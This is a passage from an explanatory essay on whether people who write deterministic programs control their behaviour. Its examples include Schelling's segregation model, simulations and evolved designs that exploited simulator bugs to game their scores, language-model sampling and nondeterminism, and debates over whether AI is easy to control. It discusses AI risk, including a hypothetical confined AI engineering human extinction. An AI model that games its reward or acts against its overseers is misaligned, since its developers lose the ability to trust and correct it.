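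His argument is stronger against plans that depend on one action and a long chain of consequences. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the example of a confined AI that makes a single remark, which changes someone's tone of voice and eventually leads to factories that kill everyone. No intelligence could foresee such a chain, but an AI that kept observing and acting wouldn't need to. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* similarly argues that proving chaos would stop such a system would require ruling out every way of avoiding or altering the chaotic parts of the world.

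Gwern's examples depend on having good places to intervene. Pinball designers put flippers at the bottom of the table and ramps that return the ball, but the atmosphere has no equivalent. AI Impacts accepts that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, but notes that they would have to adjust their interventions daily as new errors grew. In the discussion of Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter adds that a chaotic system does not stay under control once the controller loses contact with it. If the manager of the logistic-map population left when it was only a millionth away from its fixed point, the population would be fluctuating wildly again within about 20 years.

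## Simulations whose results surprise their authors

Argument B can still be defended against the example of weather models, because nobody chose the atmosphere they have to match. In many other simulations, the authors choose everything: the rules, the parameters and the starting state. No outside data arrives while the program runs, and no stranger supplies the inputs, as happened with The DAO. Both premises of argument B are then true, so if the authors still don't control the result, the inference must be invalid. A cryptographic generator is already such a case, but its designers deliberately made it impossible to steer. Simulation authors usually want rules whose effects they can understand.

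### Schelling's checkerboard

The American economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know how far individual choices could separate two groups of people without anyone organising it. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, scattered 138 counters of two colours at random over a board of 13 by 16 squares and left the other squares empty. The counters stood for people, and he moved them by hand under these rules:

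1. A person's neighbours are the people on the eight surrounding squares.
2. A person is content if at least half of these neighbours have his own colour.
3. Each discontented person in turn moves to the nearest empty square where he would be content.
4. The moves continue until everyone is content.

At the start, people of one colour shared it with 53% of their neighbours on average, and people of the other colour with 46%. After the moves, the averages were about 83% and 80%. The number of people with no neighbour of the other colour rose from 13 to 54. When Schelling moved the discontented people in a different order from the same start, the separation was even stronger, and two-thirds of them had no neighbour of the other colour. He found that the order greatly affected who ended up where but had little effect on the general character of the result.

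The separation grows because each move can cause others. When someone leaves an area where he is outnumbered, his neighbours of the same colour become more outnumbered, so some of them become discontented too. His arrival in a new area may leave someone of the other colour outnumbered there.

Wanting half of one's neighbours to be like oneself is a mild demand, since perfect mixing can satisfy it. Schelling also played the game on a line, where each person wanted at least four of the eight nearest people to be like himself. If the line were closed into a ring and the colours alternated, everyone would have exactly four, and nobody would move. But from a random order, Schelling's 70 people sorted themselves into six solid blocks, and 81.5% of neighbours had the same colour. In *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, a history of the model, Hegselmann (2017) stresses that the individuals,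 who only want to avoid being in the minority, do not aim at this result.

None of Schelling's rules mentions separate neighbourhoods either. He had suspected that he would get more separation than people expect, so the direction of the result didn't greatly surprise him. He was surprised, though, that when he made one group more demanding than the other in one run, it ended up more tightly packed. About 17% of the squares in its territory were empty, compared with 37% in the other group's.

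The result is easy to explain in hindsight. When a person has a neighbour of the other colour, that neighbour has one too, so both groups have the same total number of mixed contacts. If the groups are equal in size, one can have a higher share of neighbours of its own colour only by having more neighbours in total. Schelling remarked that one can regularly expect this, but "only after one has learned to expect it".

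### Why fixing the output is not controlling it

Let s stand for all the settings of a simulation and F(s) for the result of running it with them. Argument B correctly says that the author can choose s, and that s fixes F(s). To control the behaviour, he has to choose an s for which F(s) falls within the range Y that he wants. For this, two more things must be true:

1. At least one available s gives a result in Y. In control theory terms, Y must overlap the reachable set.
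2. The author can find such an s before the result matters.

Neither follows from the premises, so argument B is invalid for any kind of program. A person can determine a program's output without knowing what that output will be.

Schelling did gain some control over the separation. When he lowered the demand from a half to about a third, the ratio of like to unlike neighbours fell from more than 4 to less than 1.5, so he could then choose between strong and slight separation. He had chosen every setting in the first run too, but he did not know what the settings would do until he looked at the results.

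Someone could repair argument B by adding the premise that the makers know, or can find out in time, which settings produce the output they want. The argument then works, but the premise needs evidence for each system, and the fact that people wrote the code is not evidence for it.

The makers may still be responsible for the output, but a person can be responsible for a result they could neither prevent nor deliberately cause.

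### Searching for the right settings

One run shows what a simulation does with given settings, but finding settings that produce a desired result requires a search. A model with 20 parameters that can each take ten values has 10²⁰ combinations. At a million runs per second, trying them all would take about three million years.

Modellers rarely have to try every combination of parameters. If a small change in a parameter makes a small change in the result, they can start anywhere and keep the changes that bring the result closer to the target. Training a neural network is a search of this kind, with billions of parameters. The method works less well when the result jumps suddenly, or when every small change makes the result worse even though a much better combination exists elsewhere. Modellers also cannot use it to choose the exact course of a chaotic model far into the future.

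Mathematics sometimes makes the search unnecessary, as with the small random number generator whose cycle length can be worked out from its rule. Schelling's model has no such formula. VoxEU's *Thomas Schelling, methodological subversive* notes that the model can be described in a couple of paragraphs, but its properties are extremely difficult to deduce. According to American Scientist (2013), researchers had simulated dozens of variants without being certain how the separation depends on people's demands, or even whether the moves always come to an end. Two groups of computer scientists then proved some results for a version close to Schelling's original.

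### Calibrating a climate model

Modellers who want to represent something real aim to match observations. They *verify* the program by checking that it carries out their equations correctly, for example on a simple case whose answer they know. They *calibrate* it by adjusting uncertain parameters until its output matches observations. They *validate* it by comparing its output with observations they did not use for calibration.

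Climate models need all three. Like weather models, they estimate processes smaller than their grid boxes with formulas whose parameters nobody can measure directly. *The Algorithmic Planet* (Michalak and Platt, 2026) describes how limited the observations are. Weather forecasters can check today's forecast against tomorrow's weather, but climate models cover many decades, and the records are short by comparison. Researchers also can't run a controlled experiment on a second Earth in which only the carbon dioxide is raised.

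With so few observations, different settings can fit the same data. A deliberately simple model illustrates the problem. Suppose that

warming = s × (g − a)

where g is the heating from greenhouse gases, a is the cooling from particles of air pollution, which reflect sunlight, and s is the number of degrees of warming per unit of heating. Suppose also that g has so far been 3 units, that the Earth has warmed by 1.5 degrees, and that nobody knows s or a. In a future with more greenhouse gases and clean air, g is 5 and a is 0.

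| | s | a so far | Warming so far | Future warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 degrees | 3 degrees |
| Model 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 degrees | 5 degrees |

Both models fit the past perfectly, but their forecasts are two degrees apart. The numbers are made up, and real modellers can use many other observations to rule out bad combinations. But Michalak and Platt note that climate scientists still debate how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause.

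Schelling had the same problem on his board. In another run, people wanted at least three neighbours of their own colour and didn't care how many of the other colour they had. Just over 75% of neighbours were alike, and 38% of people had no neighbour of the other colour, compared with 39% in the earlier run, where everyone demanded that half their neighbours share their colour. The psychologist James Sakoda published a more general checkerboard model shortly before Schelling's. Hegselmann reports that in Sakoda's model, people who disliked the other group formed about the same final pattern even if they were neutral towards their own.

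A researcher who matched such a model to the map of a real city therefore couldn't tell which preferences the residents had, or whether those preferences had caused the segregation. Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and differences in income. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of research notes, calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation in America arose. A city government that tried to reduce segregation by changing people's preferences might be adjusting the wrong thing, even if the model fitted the map perfectly.

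### Control without following the steps

A processor can carry out about a billion operations per second. A person who checked one operation per second without sleeping would need about 32 years to check one second of the processor's work. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls such a calculation *epistemically opaque*, meaning that no person can follow all the steps from input to output. A programmer can inspect any one of the steps, but there are too many to inspect them all.

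Humphreys argued in 2004 that opacity can reduce our understanding. With traditional models, people understood a result by dividing the calculation into steps and checking that each was acceptable, both alone and together with the others. Lenhard (2005), in *Surprised by a Nanowire*, replies that programmers do divide simulations into parts but judge the parts by how the whole model behaves. They calibrate the parameters together and accept the combination if the overall result is reasonable. As a result, one error can mask another. In the small climate model, a value of s that is too high goes unnoticed if a is also too high.

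Lenhard's main claim is that people can control what they cannot follow. His first example is a simulation published in 1990 by Uzi Landman, a physicist at Georgia Tech, and his colleagues. It used well-known laws for the forces between atoms to model a nickel tip touching a sheet of gold. Gold atoms jumped to the tip as it approached, and when the researchers pulled the tip away, a gold wire about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) thick formed behind it. Landman was amazed, because gold is not supposed to behave like this. Some years later, experimenters confirmed the result with an atomic force microscope, which feels surfaces with a very fine tip.

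In a second simulation, Landman's group looked at a lubricant between two sliding surfaces. When the gap was only nanometres wide, the lubricant's long molecules formed layers and the friction rose. Making the width of the gap oscillate slightly broke up the layers and lowered the friction. The researchers couldn't trace the calculation from the atomic forces to the friction, but they had found a way to reduce the friction.

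Lenhard argues that by varying a simulation's settings and watching pictures of the results, a researcher can get a feeling for how the model behaves, which may be enough to design a working device. He calls this "understanding by control". He contrasts it with a standard that the physicist Richard Feynman took from Paul Dirac, under which someone understands an equation if he can work out what its solutions are like without solving it. Lenhard concedes that simulations don't meet that standard.

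An operator who reliably gets the friction she wants has control of it, even if critics object, as Lenhard anticipates, that this isn't really understanding. The more serious objection is that Landman controlled the friction *in the model*. Someone who finds a setting by trial and error, without knowing why it works, can't tell under which conditions it will stop working, or whether it works only because of a mistake in the program.

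Lenhard raises this problem himself, and his answer is to test the results on the real system. Aircraft makers design with simulations but still build prototypes, and doctors run clinical trials after experiments on animals, whose bodies are also opaque in important ways. This is a good answer where such tests are possible, but Lenhard also cites Landman's view that simulation is often the only way to explore what happens at the nanometre scale. In those cases, a researcher may have excellent control of the model but be unable to tell whether she could control the system it represents.

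### Designs that exploited the simulator

A good deal of evidence for the objection comes from *digital evolution*, an automatic method of searching for good designs. The program starts with random designs, runs each one in a simulator and gives it a score. It copies the highest-scoring designs, makes small random changes to the copies and repeats the process, often for thousands of rounds. The researchers write the simulator and the scoring formula, but the search produces the designs.

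Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 first-hand accounts of searches that surprised the people running them. They chose these from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the accounts can't be used to estimate how common such surprises are. Lehman and colleagues think the most common kind in the field is probably a gap between the result researchers wanted and the result they rewarded.

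In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims used the method to design simulated creatures made of blocks. He wanted them to walk, so he scored each creature by its average speed during ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some of them turned a somersault, which carried them further. Sims had chosen the gravity, the friction and the scoring formula, and under those rules falling was an easier way to get a high score than walking. He solved the problem by giving each creature time to collapse before he started measuring.

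Sims also wanted creatures that could swim. This time, the search produced some that twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at impossible speeds. The cause was the Euler method, a simple way to calculate motion in small time steps of length h. It assumes that speed and force stay constant during each step. For a weight that swings on a spring with frequency ω (in radians per second), this assumption multiplies the energy at every step by

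1 + (hω)²

although the true energy stays the same. If hω is 0.01, the energy grows by only about 1% in 100 steps, which nobody would notice. If the weight swings ten times as fast, the energy grows by 170% in the same 100 steps. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a weight on a spring, but the error was of the same type. Fast twitching produced energy from nothing, and the creatures used it to swim. Sims had chosen the Euler method himself, and it worked well for ordinary motion. He had no reason to examine how it handled extreme twitching until the search produced creatures that depended on it.

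In 1997 the software engineer Robert Feldt searched for a program to brake aircraft landing on an aircraft carrier. Each aircraft hooked onto a cable, and the program controlled the pressure on two drums that held the cable back. Feldt's formula gave high scores to programs that stopped the aircraft with little force on the aircraft, cable and pilot. He expected the search to take many rounds, but it produced nearly perfect scores almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

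The winning programs braked with enormous force. The simulator stored the force in limited memory, and a number that was too large started again from zero, like the mileage counter of an old car, so the simulator sometimes recorded a catastrophic force as zero. Feldt fully controlled the simulator's formulas and the score, and the search met his written goal almost perfectly. On a real carrier, the same programs would have destroyed the aircraft. Someone who had learned to brake aircraft only from this simulator, as Lenhard's researcher learns to reduce friction, would have learned to brake with the same destructive force.

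Feldt discovered the error because the scores looked too good for such a hard problem, and Sims discovered his by watching the creatures move. Both could then safely correct the program and run it again, since no real aircraft or swimmer depended on the first result. After Sims removed the errors, the search produced creatures that moved in physically possible ways. Checking the results and correcting the program is another example of feedback, and it gave Feldt and Sims the control over the behaviour that their choice of settings had not.

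Corrections of this kind don't always work the first time. The computer scientist William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new stable arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow cages known as buckyballs. Stable arrangements have low energy, so the search looked for the lowest energy according to a formula that the physicists had checked thoroughly. The search produced an arrangement with all the atoms at the same point, which is physically impossible. The physicists changed the formula to exclude this and ran the search again. The next result also had very low energy but violated a different law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

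## Language models

A language model that writes replies without using software tools shares features with random number generators, weather models and simulations. Its neural network uses the text so far to calculate a score for every word fragment in its vocabulary. The program then picks a fragment, usually using pseudorandom numbers, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

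The table compares a language model with an ordinary random number generator, a physics-based weather model and Schelling's checkerboard.

| | Random number generator | Weather model | Checkerboard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rules come from | A designer, who can often prove what they do | Physics, plus adjustments to uncertain parameters | The author | Training, which sets billions of parameters |
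| Who supplies the inputs | The owner, through the seed | Instruments that measure the atmosphere | The author | Mostly users |
| Why exact prediction fails | Outsiders don't know the seed | Small errors in the starting state grow | Nobody knows a shortcut | Random draws, unknown messages and no known shortcut |
| What people can predict | How often each number occurs | The chance of rain | The general pattern, after some runs | How often some kinds of reply occur, after testing |
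| How people recognise a fault | The numbers fail a statistical test | The forecasts don't match the weather | The program breaks its own rules | Often only by judging the reply |

Language models differ most from the other examples in their inputs and in how hard their faults are to detect. Strangers write most of the messages a chatbot receives, and some of them try to make it misbehave, whereas Schelling placed every counter himself and nobody chooses the weather to make a forecast fail. A program can easily check that a list is in order, but there is no comparable check for whether a reply contains good medical advice.

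### Sampling and temperature

The random draws are the part that most resembles a random number generator. Let sᵢ be the score of fragment i. The program turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where exp(x) is the number e ≈ 2.718 raised to the power x, and Σⱼ adds up the values for all the fragments. T is the *temperature*, a positive number that the developer or the user chooses.

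Suppose there are three fragments, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At a temperature of 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%.

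The program then draws a random number between 0 and 1. If it draws 0.7, it picks the second fragment at a temperature of 1, because 0.7 is just above the first fragment's share of 0.665. At a temperature of 0.5, the same draw picks the first fragment. The formula would divide by zero at a temperature of 0, so at that setting programs always pick the fragment with the highest score, which is called *greedy decoding*.

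Temperature lets the developer control how varied the replies are, but it doesn't change which fragment has the highest score. If the fragment with a score of 2 begins a false statement and the one with a score of 1 begins the true one, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of the false statement from 66.5% to 86.7%.

Random draws make the exact wording of a long reply almost impossible to predict. Even if the most likely fragment had a probability of 99% at every step, the chance that a reply of 1,000 fragments contained the most likely one every time would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Many of the other replies would mean nearly the same thing, so this matters little to someone who only wants a correct answer.

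A language model's output is harder to predict statistically than a random number generator's. Anyone who runs a model can see the exact probability of each possible next fragment of text, but only for the text the model is working on. To learn how often the model gives dangerous advice, a developer has to collect many replies and count the dangerous ones. If she finds none in 1,000, the true rate could still be 0.3%, since at that rate a sample of 1,000 would contain no dangerous replies about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At a million replies a day, that rate would mean 3,000 dangerous ones. The estimate holds only if users' questions resemble the ones she tested.

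She can control some things without testing. If she sets a fragment's score to minus infinity, its probability is 0 whatever the user types, just as the program that caps its output at 100 never prints 101. She could ban a particular word this way if she blocked every combination of fragments that spells it. But she can't ban false statements, because no list of fragments covers them.

### Why the output varies at temperature 0

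The same prompt often produces different replies even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draws and so should always give the same result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which a large open model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, the setting for greedy decoding. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, because Queens is part of New York City.

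The variation starts with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits of each number and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the other 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then rounds the total of 1,008 to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

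The standard calculations in language models don't depend on which part of the processor finishes first. When the researchers multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit. The lab therefore rejects a common explanation for unpredictable output in these models, that the processor's many parts finish, and so add numbers, in an unpredictable order.

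A language model's output can vary because the server processes several users' requests together. The size of the group affects how the server divides up the additions, so the rounding changes slightly when the server is busier. If two text fragments have almost equal scores, this tiny change can reverse their order, and every later fragment depends on the one the program picked. Lorenz's weather simulations diverged in a similar way after he left off three digits.

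Whether the system is deterministic therefore depends on what counts as an input, as Lee argued about software in general. The server gives the same replies whenever it receives the same set of requests, so it is deterministic if all the requests count as inputs. It is not deterministic for a single user, who can't see or choose the other requests.

The researchers fixed the problem by making the server add numbers in the same order for groups of any size. All 1,000 replies were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fastest version of the fix increased running time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34% for its own server software. The software also lets users set a seed for each request, so they can repeat a reply even when the temperature is above 0.

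Repeatability makes errors easier to track down, as a known seed does in a simulation. It can also help with training. In one of the lab's experiments, a model learned from rewards for its own answers to mathematics problems. The program that generated the answers rounded numbers differently from the one that adjusted the weights, and the rewards collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when both programs used identical arithmetic, though a statistical correction for the difference also prevented the collapse.

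But a repeatable reply can still be bad. If the model had given the wrong birthplace for Feynman, the fix would have made it give that same answer 1,000 times. The guarantee also applies only to an identical prompt. If a user words the question differently, the developer has to run the model again to learn what it writes.

### Testing control by prompts

Users mainly influence a language model by telling it what they want. Cheng and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested in January 2026 how far this gives them control, using the standard definition of controllability, under which every output in a range must be reachable from every starting state. Their main test concerned how formal a text is, on a scale from 0% to 100%:

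1. Another language model wrote the opening of a conversation, which served as the starting state.
2. The researchers asked the tested model for a story with a randomly chosen formality.
3. A separate neural network scored the formality of the result.
4. If the score was off, an automatic message stated the requested and the actual figures and asked the model to try again, up to a total of five turns.

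In one version the request stood alone. In the other, it came with five sample texts whose stated formality ranged from 0% to 100%.

Nobody can try every request, so the researchers worked out how many they needed to sample. Divide the scale into N bands, and ignore any band that a random request produces with a probability below p. The chance that m requests all miss one particular remaining band is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance that they miss at least one of the bands is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below a chosen limit δ, it is enough to have

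m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

m must also be at least N. For ten bands, with p and δ both 5%, the formula gives 104 requests. When the researchers checked it on one model, about 40 requests were enough, so the formula gives a conservative estimate.

The sampling was repeated for 57 random openings, and a band was kept only if the model reached it from all of them. A band reachable from fewer than 90% of openings would pass this test less than 0.25% of the time. "Fully controllable" therefore means, with 95% confidence, that the requests can produce each band from at least 90% of openings.

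Without sample texts, none of the three tested models was fully controllable within five turns, and all three tended to write too formally. With five sample texts, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Success at one task poorly predicted success at another. The table shows how much of the desired range was controllable when the request included five sample texts.

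| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Not all | All | All |
| An even or an odd number | Not all | All | Not all |
| Average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

SmolLM3-3B usually produced the kind of number the researchers asked for, but it failed from too many starting states to count as controllable. A model can therefore have a high average score even if control fails from some starting states.

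Feedback worked less well than it did for the scooter. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for a formality of 25.65%, its first attempt scored 12.27% and its second 25.24%. But when they asked for 96.31%, its first four attempts all scored between 99.62% and 99.72%. It changed only a few words at a time, such as "at once" to "immediately", and its fifth attempt repeated the second word for word. Nobody knew how much a message about formality would change the text, whereas the scooter's developer knew roughly how far each correction would move the scooter.

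Among versions of Qwen with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the controllable range grew with size. Without examples, the largest version still missed the requested formality by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with the 33 points expected if formality were random.

Image models also performed poorly on simple requests. Cheng and colleagues asked for 0 to 20 objects on a white background, for 80 kinds of object. The best model, FLUX-s, typically had an average error of about 3.5 objects. When they asked for an object in a corner or the centre, the models tended to put it in the centre. In a test of colour saturation, two models produced images across the whole range, which the researchers call "theoretically controllable". But the saturation had almost no connection with the request (a correlation below 0.1), and elsewhere they describe it as not controllable. The second description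 is more accurate for users, who cannot choose a level of saturation if the output barely depends on their request, even if the model can produce every level.

The main tests of language models used greedy decoding, so random sampling didn't cause the failures. When the researchers repeated the tests at a temperature of 0.7, the broad results stayed the same, though the models followed requests less accurately. The greedy decoding results are further evidence against argument B, because removing the randomness didn't give users control.

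The results don't settle how controllable today's leading models are. The three main models had only three or four billion parameters, and the trend with size suggests that larger ones would do better. The researchers also used fixed wordings for their requests, so a model that failed the test might have succeeded with another prompt. Indeed, they checked by hand that some prompt could produce the extreme levels of formality. Cheng and colleagues say that their guarantees apply only to the requests, openings and scoring method they chose. Their method can also assess changes to a model's inner workings, but they mainly tested prompts, and developers have many other ways to control a model.

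### Access to the weights

In their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that developers can shape a neural network more directly than parents can shape a child's brain. Parents can only set an example and reward or punish the child, whereas developers can read and change any number in the network and calculate which changes would bring about a desired behaviour. Developers can also test a model in many simulated situations and reset it after each one, so that it can't adapt to the tests. Belrose and Pope put the risk that AI will cause human extinction at about 1%.

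This is much better than argument B, which includes no reason to think that developers can find the weights they need. *Gradient descent*, which adjusts the weights step by step during training, is a practical way to find them. But it finds weights that work on the examples the developers provide, and the model may behave differently on other inputs.

A network with only two weights can illustrate the problem. Suppose a shop trains it to decide on refunds. Let a be 1 if the customer has a receipt and 0 if not, and let b be 1 if the customer is polite and 0 if not. The network calculates

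score = v × a + w × b

and the shop pays if the score is above 0.5. In the training examples, every customer with a receipt happens to be polite, and every customer without one is rude. The right score is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. The loss is the squared difference between the network's score and the right one.

For a polite customer with a receipt, the loss changes at the same rate, 2(v + w − 1), with respect to both weights. Rude customers without receipts have no effect because both of their inputs are 0. Training therefore always changes v and w by the same amount. If the random starting weights are v = 0.5 and w = 0.1, both rise by 0.2, and training ends with v = 0.7 and w = 0.3. Starting at v = 0.1 and w = 0.5 instead gives v = 0.3 and w = 0.7.

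Both networks get every training example right. But when a polite customer without a receipt asks for a refund, the first network scores the request 0.3 and the shop refuses, while the second scores it 0.7 and the shop pays.

The shop's owner has full access to the weights. Because there are only two, she can see that the second network rewards politeness, and set w to 0 and v to 1. If there were billions of weights, and nobody had given any of them a meaning, she could still fix the problem by adding examples of polite customers without receipts, but she would first have to realise that her examples included none.

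Critics of Belrose and Pope also distinguish access to a model's numbers from an explanation of its behavior. Designers can usually work out fairly quickly why an aircraft tends to tilt in thin air. When a language model reliably gives a strange answer, however, its developers can look up every number involved and still need years to find an explanation that a person could understand. Developers don't always need an explanation, though. They can train a model to stop giving a particular answer without knowing why it gave it, just as Lenhard's researchers reduced friction in a simulation they couldn't follow step by step.

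Critics also reply that the argument depends on how current language models work. Their weights normally stay fixed while they answer, so a developer can run thousands of tests on identical copies. If a system changed its own weights as it worked, earlier tests would predict its later behavior less reliably. Critics add that even an easy method of control would protect nobody from developers who didn't use it because of competition or carelessness.

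Belrose and Pope are right that access to a model's weights gives developers far more power than users have. The control this gives them over its behaviour depends on how well their examples and tests cover the situations in which it will be used.

### Grown or crafted

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted". They argue that engineers understand the training procedure, but nobody designed the weights it produces or knows how those weights generate the behaviour, so developers can't count on training to give a powerful system the aims they intended. The refund networks are a small example, because the shop chose the formula, the examples and the loss, but not the weight of 0.7 for politeness.

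A common reply is that training is less erratic than the word "grown" suggests. Both refund networks reached a loss of zero, and anyone could have predicted this without knowing the starting weights. Similar regularities exist in large models. Before GPT-4 was finished, OpenAI predicted its final loss from much smaller models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. It fitted their results to a curve of the form

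L(C) = a × Cᵇ + c

where C is the computing power spent on training and b is negative, so that the loss falls smoothly towards c as C increases. The prediction was accurate.

This is a success, but the loss only measures how well a model predicts text on average. Two models with the same loss can answer the same question differently, just as two refund networks with a loss of zero respond differently to a polite customer without a receipt. A developer who can forecast the loss still has to test the model to find out how it behaves.

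Saying that a language model is "grown" doesn't show that its developers lack control over it either. Farmers didn't design wheat's cells, but they grow it reliably because they have long experience of how it responds to soil, water and weather. AI developers have less experience to rely on, since they keep training larger models with new methods. That is a better reason for concern than the fact that nobody wrote the weights by hand.

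David Manheim's essay *AI Is Not Software* draws a related contrast between software and AI. People expect that somebody designed what a program does, and that a programmer can fix a fault by finding and correcting the responsible lines. This is true of the code that runs a language model, which does little more than multiply numbers and pick fragments of text. But the model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, and no line of code makes the second refund network pay polite customers.

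Whether Manheim's title is literally true depends on definitions. A neural network's code and weights together form a program, which can be deterministic. But his contrast weakens Milton Mueller's reply that people can reprogram a faulty machine. To fix a language model, developers usually have to train it further, change its instructions or filter its replies. They then have to test it again, because a change that corrects one answer may alter others.

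### Prompts and copyright

American copyright law makes control over AI output a practical question. Copyright protects only what a human author has created, so someone who claims copyright in an AI-generated picture has to show that its creative content is hers. The US Copyright Office published a report on such claims on 29 January 2025. According to the Library of Congress's *Inside the Copyright Office’s Report, Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the report concludes that copyright covers AI output only where a person has determined enough of the expressive elements, for example by creatively arranging or changing the output, and that writing prompts isn't enough.

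The Office illustrated this with a prompt for a picture of a cat. According to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the image included the elements in the prompt, but the prompt had not specified the cat's breed, colouring, pose or expression, the clothes under its robe, or an out-of-place human hand. Law360's *AI Art Needs Human Input For Copyrights, Gov't Report Says* adds that the Office also called many popular systems unpredictable because the same prompt can produce different results.

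If an image generator produced exactly the same cat every time it was given a prompt that didn't name a breed, the user could predict the picture after one attempt, but she still wouldn't have chosen the breed. Skadden's *Copyright Office Publishes Report on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Materials* (2025) notes that the Copyright Office's report mentions systems in which users can set a seed to get more consistent results. A seed can make a picture repeatable, but by itself it doesn't let the user decide what the picture looks like.

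The Office also rejected the argument that refining a prompt many times makes the user an author. According to Skadden, it regarded this as a claim based on effort, which copyright doesn't reward, and held that each new output is still the system's interpretation of the instructions. Someone who keeps revising her prompt may well get a picture she likes, so she has enough control to reach one of a wide range of acceptable results. The Office requires a narrower kind of control, over how the picture expresses her idea.

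The courts have not yet decided how much control a person must have over an AI's output to count as its author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision on 2 March 2026. But the applicant had named a machine as the only author. National Law Review's *OUTPUT v. INPUT* explains that the court expressly left open the harder case of a person who claims to have used AI as a tool.

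Jason Allen's lawsuit against the Copyright Office concerns an image he made with the program Midjourney in 2022. He generated a set of images, picked his favourite and altered it with other software. The Office offered to register his own changes if he gave up any claim to the part Midjourney had generated, and he refused. In its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, filed on 16 January 2026, the Office argues that Allen contributed ideas and a selection, but "did not control the expressive visual elements".

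Allen's answer resembles the case against argument A. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, he argues that the Office is holding AI users to a stricter standard than photographers, who receive copyright even when chance affects their pictures. He is right that unpredictability can't be the whole test, since a photographer doesn't know exactly how a wave will break. But she chooses where to stand, what to include and when to press the shutter, and those choices directly determine much of the picture. It is harder to tell whether Allen's prompts determined as much of his. The case was still pending when *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) discussed it.

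The Office's finding concerns users who write prompts, not developers who can retrain the model, and it applies only to technology that was generally available in 2025. According to National Law Review, the analysis may change if new tools give users more direct and predictable control over the details.

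## Programs that search for ways to reach a goal

A chess program, unlike a random number generator or a weather model, compares possible actions and picks the one that best serves a goal. Spectators can often predict that a strong program will win, even though they usually can't predict its moves.

### Unpredictable moves and predictable wins

A traditional chess program chooses each move as follows:

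1. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on to a certain depth.
2. It scores every position at the end of these sequences, for example by adding up the values of the remaining pieces.
3. It works backwards, assuming that the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the program.
4. It plays the move that leads to the best score under this assumption.

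Suppose the program looks only one move and one reply ahead. Move A captures a pawn, and the opponent has two possible replies. One leads to a score of 1, and the other captures the program's queen and leads to a score of −9. The replies to move B lead to scores of 0 and 0.5. Each move is worth the lowest score it can lead to, so A is worth −9, B is worth 0, and the program plays B. Many modern programs use a neural network to score the positions, but they still search through possible moves.

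A spectator can't do this calculation in her head. With 30 legal moves per turn, there are 30⁶ = 729 million ways to play the next three moves on each side. Even if she had a 90% chance of guessing each of the program's moves, her chance of predicting all 40 of its moves in a game would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. If the program is deterministic, she could learn its next move by running a copy, so the difficulty comes from the amount of calculation, not chance.

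Predicting the winner is much easier. Chess federations use the Elo system, which gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, her expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 10/11 ≈ 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 100/101 ≈ 0.99. If no games are drawn, a player with a lead of 400 points has a 99.9% chance of winning a ten-game match. Someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can make this prediction from the ratings alone.

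### A random player with Kasparov's habits

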